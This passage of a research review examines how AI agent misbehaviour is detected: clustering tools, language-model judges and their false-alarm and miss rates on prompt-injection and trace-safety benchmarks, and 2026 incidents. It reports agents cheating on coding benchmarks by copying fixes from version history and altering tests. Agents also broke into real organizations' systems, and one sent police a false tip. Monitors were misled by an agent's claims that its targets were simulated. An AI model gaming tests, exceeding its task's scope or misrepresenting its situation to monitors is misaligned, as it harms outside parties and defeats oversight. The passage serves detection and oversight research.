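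Comparing groups helps less consistently than the overall results suggest. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, a list that favored the target group's most common kinds of action did about as well as the full method. The comparison mattered on ImpossibleBench, where it moved the first case from position 62 to position 4. But the position without the comparison varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72.

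These figures also hold only if the reviewer recognizes cheating on sight. Zhong and colleagues identified the cases with fixed rules, and on SWE-bench the rule counted every "git log" or "git show" command. Programmers use both constantly, so a reviewer who saw one of them third on a list could easily pass over it, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it judged such a command. A cluster of similar commands on the map suggests cheating more strongly.

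Reviewers would still read mostly harmless actions. Of the first 20 actions on the list, an average of 5.6 were cheating on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. The low counts are partly deliberate, because the list moves on to other kinds of behavior after the first cheating action.

### Why rarity did badly

Of these methods, ordering actions by distance alone is the closest to looking for whatever is most unusual. On average, it did worse than random order in all three tests, although the results varied a lot and, according to the paper's text, it did worse in only two. Agents do many odd things once, and a list that favors isolated actions puts these ahead of further examples of a repeated pattern.

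The cheating was unusual only by comparison with other groups. Within the groups that cheated, it was not especially rare, making up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0, 3.3% of iQuest-Coder-V1's on SWE-bench and 1.1% of GPT-5's on the impossible tasks.

Outlier clustering does make that comparison. It learns clusters from the other groups' actions and ranks the target group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters, like a novelty detector that uses the other groups as its reference set. Although Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its settings separately for each test, it ranked the first case on SWE-bench 87th, three times as far down as random order. They explain that the method cannot tell a one-off oddity from something an agent does repeatedly.

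In these tests, behaving differently from other agents was a weak sign of cheating, but doing so repeatedly was a much stronger one. The result may not hold for other harms or other detectors. The researchers tried one clustering algorithm on a two-dimensional map and did not try Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor on full embeddings. The behaviors they were trying to detect were also all habits, which favors a method that looks for repetition.

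### Harm that a comparison would miss

A company that runs one agent has no obvious second group for comparison. It could compare the new version with the old one, or one department's sessions with another's, but harmless differences would stand out too.

Harm that every group shares disappears from the map. If a share s of the other groups behaves exactly like the target group and the rest never do, the density difference shrinks to

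Δ = (1 − s) f

On Commit0, if 4 of the 14 other models had used the history as heavily as MiniMax-M2.5, the difference between it and them would have been 29% smaller, and if all 14 had, there would have been no difference. Models could well share a behavior like this when companies train them in similar ways. According to the post announcing Hodoscope, Claude Opus used the history shortcut too.

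A single catastrophic action is even harder to find. Suppose an agent deletes a database once in 26,375 actions. A reviewer reading in random order would need to read about 13,000 actions on average to find it. Hodoscope's map would show only the bump from that one action, and its ranked list, which stops at 500 actions per group by default, might omit it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehavior in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and they expect finding it to require extra assumptions or targeted supervision.

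All three tests involved coding agents cheating on benchmarks. Cheating raises an agent's score on many tasks, so it leaves many similar actions behind. Fraud spread over thousands of small payments might leave a similar pattern, but nobody has tested the tool on financial or physical harm.

### Comparing models and stages of training

Researchers have also compared a model with its own earlier versions. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play the board game Diplomacy. To find behavior that became more or less common during training, they passed the games' transcripts through a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They checked which features rose or fell.

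One feature tracked duplicate messages. The training reward included 0.02 points per message in some phases of the game, so the agent had learned to send the same message repeatedly. While investigating this, the researchers noticed something they had not set out to find, which was that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, even though these earned nothing.

In their user studies, three experts judged 90% of the hypotheses from a language model that summarized the games to be helpful. But only 3 of those 14 hypotheses significantly helped other language models tell early excerpts from late ones, compared with 26 of 29 groups of related features. When 32 volunteers tried the same task, one feature-based hypothesis raised their accuracy by 52 points and another lowered it by 28. The excerpts were short, and some did not contain the behavior in question. Even so, any method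 that relies on people to interpret patterns needs an independent check, such as the rerun of Commit0.

Similar methods compare two models' answers to the same prompts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) subtracts the frequency of each feature in one set of texts from its frequency in the other. Hodoscope does the same subtraction but adds a map. The feature-based method found larger differences than methods that asked a language model to compare the texts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a simpler procedure, in which a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers and a program clusters them, and found it competitive with the feature-based approach. Both papers studied models' answers, so they don't show how well either method would work on long traces of tool calls.

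### How much the investigator has to know

Some tools for exploring traces need no comparison group and no description of misbehavior. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a social science method in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list. Language models label what happens in each trace, group the labels into categories, and revise the categories with each new batch. On three benchmarks, the resulting categories covered 74% to 91% of the kinds of failure that human experts had named. They also included some that the experts had missed, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

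The process stops when two batches in a row add hardly any new categories. This is sensible for common failures, but the process will probably stop before it reaches an action that occurs once in 10,000 traces. The system also merges new categories into existing ones when they match, so it could put an unprecedented action in a familiar category. The tests covered failed tasks, not dangerous behavior.

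*AgentHabit* (2026) also asks an open-ended question: it gives a language model several traces of the same task and asks how they differ, without fixing the number of differences in advance. But the model may not say which way of working is better, and the instructions rule out differences that single out individual traces, so a theft in only one trace would not qualify.

Other tools start from a broad idea of what is wrong. *TraceDance* (2026) used a language model to extract "potentially undesirable" behavior from 20,000 real sessions with two agent programs. A stronger model grouped the findings, and people then picked out the recurring kinds, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. This selection again excludes a disaster that has happened only once. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) has a model read a cluster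 of traces together and describe any cheating in its own words. The investigator has to suspect cheating but does not need to know its form.

Zhong and colleagues put two widely used tools, Docent and Inspect Scout, in the category of tools that must be given a specific behavior to look for. The documentation for both suggests a less strict division. Docent comes from the research organization Transluce. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model summarizes "any mistakes the agent made" in each of 100 traces and then clusters the answers. The investigator supplies a question, but it can be very broad. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts Docent* reports an early success in finding problems with the test environment. Docent revealed that a benchmark was missing software packages, and adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

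Even a broad question assumes something about what to look for. For example, a model looking for mistakes may overlook an agent that copied the official fix. Transluce's *Docent Agent* advises users to be precise about what counts as a failure, which makes the results more useful but narrows the search.

Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs, runs "scanners" over traces. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is in a test, and for calls to unavailable tools. Each looks for a predefined signal. Dubois and colleagues recommend exploring the traces more loosely first, such as by asking a model to sort them into known categories plus an "other" category with an explanation.

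Searching existing traces can reveal only what agents have already done. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) instead used automated techniques to provoke unexpected behavior in simulation, and cataloged more than 1,300 patterns. An investigator could use such a catalog, or a cluster found with Hodoscope, to write a scanner that counts how often the same behavior occurs in real sessions.

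## Language-model judges and actions without precedent

With Hodoscope, a person decides whether an unusual action is wrong. Language-model judges make that decision themselves and can do so without a reference set or examples of the harm. One judge worked well on a benchmark where every detector trained on other data failed. But judges raise many false alarms and can miss a harmful action that looks like a sensible way to do the task.

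### Judging an action by its purpose

A novelty detector compares an action with past actions, while a judge compares it with the user's request or a principle such as "never change the tests", and uses general knowledge from its training text for whatever these leave unstated. A judge that is given the IT department's request can therefore accept an office agent's first password change, which a novelty detector would flag. It can also flag the banking agent's addition of an attacker as a beneficiary, even if adding beneficiaries is routine for a bank, because the user asked only about a loan.

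Instructing a judge to check whether an agent's actions serve the user's purpose can cover harms that nobody has listed. If a user asks for a weather report, the agent has no reason to transfer money, delete files or do anything else unrelated to the weather. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes such a judge, which flags calls to unrelated functions, harmful operations that the user did not request, and private data that has nothing to do with the request. The judge does not flag related actions that help accomplish the user's goal.

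This exception is necessary because agents have to do many things that users never mention, but it also covers some improper shortcuts. For example, an agent that copies the official fix for a bug is helping to accomplish the user's goal. To flag this shortcut, a judge needs either a principle that forbids it or enough knowledge of the situation to infer why it is wrong.

### How AlignmentCheck works

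AlignmentCheck is a judge in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta's open-source collection of safeguards for agents. According to Meta's *Alignment Check*, the judge continuously compares an agent's actions with the user's request and can examine the agent's written reasoning. Its prompt includes a few worked examples, and the underlying model needs no extra training.

At each step, the model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It returns an observation about what the agent did, a thought explaining the judgment, and a conclusion of true or false. In a sample from Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial*, a user asks an agent to book an appointment and send a confirmation, and the agent tries to attach a malicious file to the email. The judge returns "True" because the attachment is unrelated to the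 task and poses a security risk. A single "True" flags the whole trace, so longer sessions have more chances of a false alarm.

Abbasi and colleagues ran the released prompt on finished sessions, using Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judges. They gave each judge the tool names and inputs but not the results, so it never read the planted instructions and had to recognize a hijacking from what the agent did. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked.

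| Underlying model and benchmark | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 0.934 | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

AlignmentCheck had no training on either benchmark, yet it ranked the AgentDojo runs well with both models, unlike the detectors trained on AgentDrift.

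The AgentDojo rates imply that most alerts would be false alarms if 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked. The Llama version would flag 18 of the hijackings and about 170 harmless sessions. The Claude version would also flag about 18 hijackings, but only 37 harmless sessions. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is uncertain (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591) because AgentDojo has few harmless runs. On AgentDrift, the Claude version raised more false alarms than the Llama version. AgentDrift's harmless traces include many hard negatives, which may explain part of the reversal. An operator cannot assume that the underlying model with better precision on one benchmark will also be more precise on another.

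AlignmentCheck distinguished hijacked agents from agents that had merely encountered an attack. Among runs in which the attack failed, the Claude version flagged 6.3%, the Llama version flagged 21.2%, and a full-text detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8%. An agent that ignores a planted instruction has done nothing wrong, so a judge of actions should not flag most of these runs.

The judge's general knowledge includes what tool names mean. When Abbasi and colleagues masked every name in AgentDrift, the AUROC of the Llama version fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A judge may therefore be able to handle an unfamiliar tool if its name is descriptive, but could have trouble if the name is meaningless or misleading.

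The AgentDojo results may be too favorable. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, and Abbasi and colleagues warn that it may have refined the prompt with that benchmark in mind. The AgentDrift results have a different weakness, because a Llama model generated the traces and they may be familiar to the Llama judge. Neither benchmark tests unprecedented harm. Both consist of attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads, a danger Meta designed AlignmentCheck to catch.

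### The missed version-history shortcut

The experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 is evidence against relying on general knowledge. Zhong and colleagues asked Opus to look for suspicious or problematic behavior, but it judged the "git log" command to be routine until they described the exploit.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that Opus's training text may not have included this exploit because few people had written about it. A public report of the loophole dates from September 2025, but it is unknown whether the training text included that report.

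Another possible explanation is that one command did not give Opus enough information. A judge that objected to every use of "git log" would be useless. The command is suspicious here because the agent is taking a test, the project's history contains the answer, and the agent goes on to copy it. The experiment cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge about the exploit from a lack of context, but giving Opus the whole trace and the benchmark's rules, without mentioning the exploit, would help.

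### Adding six examples to the instructions

If a description of the exploit helped Opus, adding newly discovered examples to a judge's instructions might help in general. Zhong and colleagues tested this on the impossible coding tasks of ImpossibleBench. In their basic prompt, they already told the judge to look for cheating and not to believe the agent's excuses, and stated that changing the tests is never acceptable. The judge read the full trace and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

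For the second version of the prompt, the researchers spent less than ten minutes picking six cheating actions from the clusters that Hodoscope had found. For example, one agent had replaced an expected value in a test, and another had added a hidden variable to the program to pass a test. The researchers added comments on why some of these actions were wrong and told the judge that the list was incomplete.

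| Judge | AUROC, basic prompt | AUROC, with examples | Recall, basic prompt | Recall, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no reasoning | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The recall figures are for a false-positive rate of 5%. The examples improved the ranking of the two weaker judges, although GPT-4o-mini still caught no cheating at that rate. But the examples tripled the share of cheating that the strongest judge missed, from 14% to 42%.

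Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that a strong judge already recognizes the cheating in the examples, so they add little and may narrow its attention to particular patterns at the expense of broader reasoning. If so, examples could be especially harmful when the judge is looking for unprecedented actions, which by definition do not match them.

The results could also be explained by the judge becoming suspicious of honest code that mentions tests, since one comment calls special behavior for tests a clear red flag. Higher scores for honest work would lower AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate, just as lower scores for unfamiliar cheating would. The cause remains unclear because the researchers tried only one set of six examples, and the strongest judge was also the only one that used high reasoning. An operator should at least compare a judge's results with and without new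 examples before adding them permanently.

### Failure rates by category

No test of current judges cleanly holds back a category of agent harm, partly because outsiders don't know what commercial models were trained on. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) come close by testing judges with and without a description of the risks. They collected successful traces from five models and used a program to introduce one fault into each. In one type of fault, the agent sends an access key to a weather tool that doesn't need it. They cut each trace off at the fault because a live judge has to flag a call before it runs.

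The test has 12 categories with about 90 traces each, plus unaltered harmless traces. The table gives the share of faulty traces that two general-purpose models missed when they could answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The last row gives their false-positive rates.

| Fault | gpt-oss-120b, no description | gpt-oss-120b, risks described | Gemini 3 Flash, no description | Gemini 3 Flash, risks described |
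|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in a tool's description | 50% | 39% | 24% | 16% |
| Instruction planted in a tool's result | 15% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Leak of the user's personal data | 13% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Leak of an access key | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leak of internal data | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing unit or format in a tool's description | 60% | 38% | 34% | 12% |
| Call to a nonexistent tool | 78% | 39% | 31% | 4% |
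| Made-up input value | 83% | 82% | 73% | 22% |
| Extra input that nobody requested | 78% | 8% | 30% | 1% |
| Missing data type in a tool's description | 50% | 42% | 33% | 16% |
| Outdated tool | 63% | 72% | 54% | 22% |
| Tool description that contradicts the tool's name | 72% | 31% | 42% | 3% |
| *Harmless traces flagged* | 35% | 43% | 61% | 79% |

Both models caught most leaks without any description, probably because leaked passwords and personal data are familiar dangers. They missed far more of the faults in how tools are described or called. Some of these faults are barely harmful. For example, a judge could reasonably call a trace safe even though a tool's description omits a data type. But a made-up input value can be serious if it is the amount of a payment.

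Without descriptions of the risks, gpt-oss-120b flagged 35% of harmless traces. Flagging traces at random at that rate would miss 65% of the faults, and the model missed more than that in four categories. Gemini 3 Flash missed fewer faults but flagged most of the harmless traces, and describing the risks made it flag more of them.

With descriptions, gpt-oss-120b missed 8% of the unrequested inputs instead of 78%, while its false-positive rate rose by only eight points. Much like Opus with the version-history shortcut, the model could recognize this fault but did not treat it as unsafe until the instructions mentioned it. Descriptions barely helped it detect made-up values, which suggests that a judge can also fail for reasons other than not knowing what to look for.

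Specialized guard models, which companies train to recognize fixed categories of unsafe content, had the opposite problem. Without descriptions, a guard model based on Llama 3 8B flagged only 2.5% of harmless traces and caught every leak of personal data. But it missed 97% of the instructions planted in tool descriptions, 98% of those planted in results, and all leaks of internal data.

The form of the question also affects a judge's accuracy. When Qwen3-14B was given descriptions of the risks and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", it flagged about 92% of faulty traces but also 90% of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues then had it choose among five labels, one for harmless traces and four for broad types of risk. It labeled about 83% of the faulty traces correctly, and its false-positive rate fell to 16%. The change made little difference for the Gemini models. Choosing among fixed labels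 also suits unprecedented harm poorly, because a harm that matches none of the four risks might be labeled harmless.

Chen and colleagues also found that judges' scores on *TraceSafe* correlated at about 0.8 with their scores on a test of describing structured data accurately, but at only 0.05 with their resistance to jailbreaks. Much of a judge's difficulty may therefore lie in reading nested tool descriptions and inputs, rather than in knowing what is harmful. The correlation doesn't prove this, since models differ in many ways, but it suggests a clearer display of the trace might help.

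### Recognizing harm without identifying it

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on complete traces. It contains about equal numbers of generated safe and unsafe traces, averaging nine turns each. In some, a risk appears early but takes effect only several turns later. Many scenarios have both a safe and an unsafe version. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly, so many of the safe traces are hard negatives, which are easy to mistake for unsafe ones.

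The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall, and the last column recalculates precision for a 2% base rate.

| Judge | Unsafe traces missed | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 18% | 7% |
| AgentDoG, a 4-billion-parameter guard trained on traces | 11% | 61% | 3% |
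| Llama Guard 3 8B | 96% | 0.6% | 11% |

None of these judges would be practical as the only monitor at that base rate, at least if harmless sessions were as hard to classify as *ATBench*'s safe traces. Ordinary work would probably cause fewer false alarms. *ATBench* and *TraceSafe* both appeared in April 2026, so their results do not cover later models, which may do better.

Li and colleagues also asked the judges to identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. GPT-5.4 named the correct source in 33.6% of the unsafe traces, the correct failure in 13.5% and the correct harm in 30.2%. These figures measure how accurately the judge diagnosed the traces and do not show how many it missed in each category.

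The diagnoses were least accurate for risks that came through tools. GPT-5.4 identified 73.8% of the cases in which a user gave malicious instructions, but almost none of those in which the tool itself was malicious. In one example, all four judges that the researchers examined classified a trace as unsafe, but none identified that the agent had chosen a malicious tool. They assigned the case to more familiar categories, such as acting without confirmation. Some errors reflect unclear boundaries between categories, since human annotators agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time.

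When a harm is unprecedented, a correct alert is still valuable even if its explanation is wrong, but the explanation could mislead the person who reads it. For example, a security team that mistakenly believes the problem was a skipped confirmation might add a confirmation step and leave the malicious tool in place.

Any list of risk categories also needs updating. In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended *ATBench* to two more agent systems. They analyzed each new setting and then adapted the risk categories to it. An operator who gives a judge a fixed list would have to do similar work whenever agents gain new abilities, and could do it only for risks that someone has foreseen.

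### Whether a harm is new to the judge

An operator can search a novelty detector's reference set to check whether it contains a particular action. A language-model judge has no comparable record, because its knowledge comes from a vast amount of training text that outsiders usually cannot inspect. A harm that is new to the company and absent from the judge's instructions may still have appeared in that text, for example in a bug report, a security blog or a novel.

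This helps in practice because most organizations will face harms that are new to them long before they face one that is new to everyone, and a judge may recognize a harm because another organization has already published an account of it. There was a public report of the version-history exploit, but Opus still needed a reminder. A judge may have seen an account of a harm and still not connect it to the command it is evaluating.

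AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so newer models may have read its attacks or discussions of them, and a high score could partly reflect memory. GPT-5.2 classified 90.8% of traces correctly on R-Judge, a benchmark from 2024, but only 69.0% on the newer *ATBench*. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to *ATBench*'s longer traces, wider range of tools and delayed risks. Familiarity with R-Judge could also contribute, but the comparison can't separate these causes.

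A judge needs more prior knowledge to detect some harms than others. If a user asks an agent to summarize a report and the agent uses a new technique to take control of a neighboring computer, the judge can notice without understanding the technique that summarizing a report requires no access to another computer. If the user asks for lower storage costs and the agent deletes records that look redundant but are the only way to repair a damaged database, the deletion serves the request, so the judge has to know what the records are for. Tests of hijacked agents mostly measure the easier kind of judgment, because the attacker's goal usually has little to do with the user's.

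A fairer test would use harmful actions that people first described after the judge's training ended, mixed with harmless traces that contain the same commands. The judge would get the user's request and the full trace, but no description of the harm. Each new model would need fresh cases, because published cases could be used as training text.

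## How unprecedented actions were found in real incidents

Nobody designs a real incident to suit a detector, so incidents avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. In the best-documented cases of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' computers or sent false information to the police, and the company running them found out weeks or months later. The company's largest searches used filters and language models to look for a kind of incident that another company had already described, and did not compare traces with a reference set.

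### Three break-ins during security tests

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which agents got into the computers of real organizations instead. The instructions stated that the agents had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the exercises.

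| Model | What the agent did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, got into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used one company's credentials to get further into its systems | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
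| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its tests for similar cases on July 23 and found all three the next day. Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic's disclosure was the second of its kind by a major AI company that month. Anthropic does not explain in its account how anyone noticed the Hugging Face break-in, so the account is evidence only of what prompted the search.

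The earliest Anthropic case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, although finding it took a day once someone looked. The three cases involved six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that before July, the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of traces afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If reviewers had checked a random 10% of the runs, they would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would still have had to recognize what was wrong with it.

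The victims did not raise the alarm either, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach before publishing its report had not noticed the break-ins. The public registry that hosted the malicious package automatically removed it after about an hour. Its security systems had caught a familiar kind of threat, but this did not lead anyone to the agent that had published the package.

### A fourth case and a wider scan

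In a follow-up published on September 9, Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of traces from tests that also had internet access. The company had used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Staff came across the missing traces in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents.

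These traces contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search seems to have missed it because the search did not include the January trace. A better detector would not have helped unless someone had run it on those traces.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million traces, including training runs, the logs of agents working for other agents, and many tests unrelated to security. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million traces (1.9%) that passed this filter. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

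The first stage cut the number of traces per known incident from about 120 million to 2.3 million. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 working years of 2,000 hours to review all the remaining traces, so some automated review was unavoidable. But the result also depends on how well Claude recognizes incidents involving other versions of Claude. Finding the four known cases again is limited evidence that it recognizes them well, since Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

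### Were the scans looking for anything new?

Both scans searched for the kind of incident OpenAI had disclosed, in which an agent reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. Claude could in principle have noticed other kinds of harm during the second stage, but only in traces that showed signs of internet access. If an agent had quietly falsified results on an internal computer, the first stage would probably have excluded its trace.

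The January break-in happened six months before OpenAI's disclosure. By the time Anthropic found the trace, the break-in was an example of a known problem. A search of old records can therefore find actions that had no public precedent when they occurred, even if it cannot detect novelty, but only after someone else has discovered and described a similar case.

The break-ins were new to Anthropic's tests, which had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits. However, the company does not consider them a new kind of misalignment. It had already described a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task, both in milder forms.

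Anthropic took longer to reach that judgment than to find the cases. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the agents had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. Six weeks later, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. For the incident involving Mythos 5, the researchers reran the model from points in the trace with stronger evidence that the targets were real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

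Signs of internet access would have been much less useful in another test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes security exercises in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. To identify those runs, a reviewer would have had to know which online actions the exercise permitted.

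One discovery from February looks more like the detection of something unexpected. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned the habit from tasks that did mention one. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier in training, before the model had learned the habit, and changed the training tasks. The company was already watching for ways that models cheat during training, but this habit was not an obvious one to look for. The model also repeated it, which probably made it easier to spot than a single break-in.

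### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the three July cases after the fact.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors, which block actions | Caught the behavior reliably |
| Classifiers for hacking, used with the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Would have blocked two of three |
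| New monitors that read agents' written reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 case and caught the others |

The result for the hacking classifiers suggests that the agents' individual actions were familiar. They were harmful because the targets were real. But Anthropic turns these classifiers off for hacking exercises because the exercises require many of the actions they block. The classifiers would presumably have stopped many agents that attacked only the fictional target, so their success here does not show that they can tell a real break-in from a simulated one.

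Three cases are also too few to estimate recall. Even if they were a random sample of independent incidents, blocking two of three would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from 9% to 99%.

The monitors that read written reasoning failed on the case that worried Anthropic most. The trace contained evidence that the system was real, but Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to judge that no real harm was taking place. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the earlier reasoning, the copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. A monitor might therefore do better if it read the tool calls before the agent's explanation.

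The large scan also relied on a language model, but it did find the Mythos 5 case, possibly because it looked for something more specific. An agent's reasoning can cast doubt on whether an action was reckless more easily than it can hide a list of public web addresses. If that is the reason, an agent's reasoning is less likely to distort the answers to narrow questions, but investigators can ask such questions only about harms that someone has described.

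A novelty detector might have flagged the Mythos 5 run for a different reason. The agent spent part of a hacking exercise looking for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. Agents probably don't do anything similar in most such exercises, and a detector could flag this behavior without determining whether the environment was real. This is only a guess, because the detector would be less useful if many harmless runs contained equally odd detours.

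### A false tip to the police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It rated them significantly less severe than the break-ins. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The agent's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about a murder, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's report, points out that the page contained no description of the killer. The agent left the name and contact fields empty.

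The dates come mainly from a police statement, quoted by Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the tip, at 11:27 p.m. | July 18 | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | September 28 | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | October 7 | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | October 9 | 83 |

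According to Bot Mutiny, a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8 as the day Anthropic shared the finding with the police. The police called the delay unacceptable.

The department did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted it, as Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Staff then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and investigators had never received it. The spam filter prevented most of the possible harm but, as with the malicious package, did not alert anyone to what the agent had done.

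The tip went out five days before Anthropic began its July review, and the company discovered it 19 days after publishing the results of the scan of 481 million traces. The tip is consistent with the scan's conclusion, which was only that there were no other cases as severe as the break-ins, but it shows that a search for one kind of incident can guarantee little about others. Visiting websites was this agent's job, so signs of internet access would not have distinguished the false tip from thousands of harmless visits.

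Anthropic had told the agent not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A monitor that enforced this list literally would probably have allowed the tip, because a form with no name in it contains no obvious personal data and destroys nothing. Submitting a form is also an ordinary action for an agent that tries out web pages. A monitor would have to connect the content of the message with the purpose of the page, and recognize that the police might act on it, to flag the tip.

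Other cases in the report came from agents that worked around an obstacle. One agent ran commands on a university's server after it could not reach a tool there, and another queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Because both actions served the assigned task, they are the kind of harm that is hardest for language-model judges to detect.

### How incidents become classifiers

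After the July cases, Anthropic built a classifier to look for agents that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly gain internet access. It checks each tool call before it runs. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person. The company built a similar classifier for training, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

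The classifier lets a monitor recognize a type of incident that was new to Anthropic's tests. It should help if another agent finds an open connection. It would be much less relevant to the false police tip, because that agent was allowed on the internet and did not try to escape. Anthropic found the tip about a month after announcing the classifier and then needed further tools. According to Bot Mutiny, the newer tools blocked all the cases in the October report in Anthropic's tests.

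A tool should at least block the cases that prompted its development, but doing so does not show its recall on other incidents or its false-positive rate. Anthropic's August announcement describes the first classifier without giving either figure. Operators considering such a classifier would especially need the false-positive rate, because harmful runs appear to be so rare.

Anthropic does not yet seem to rely on its monitors alone. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. This protects outsiders from many kinds of harm, including kinds nobody has described, but it also prevents the company from testing agents on the live web.

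A less restrictive approach is to tell monitors the limits of each task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which targets and actions are in scope, and to run a live monitor with this information that can end any run that goes out of scope. Such a monitor does not need a description of every possible violation. It could have flagged an attack on a company outside the list of targets, however the agent carried it out. It would still depend on well-written limits, and Haiku's instructions did not mention forms.

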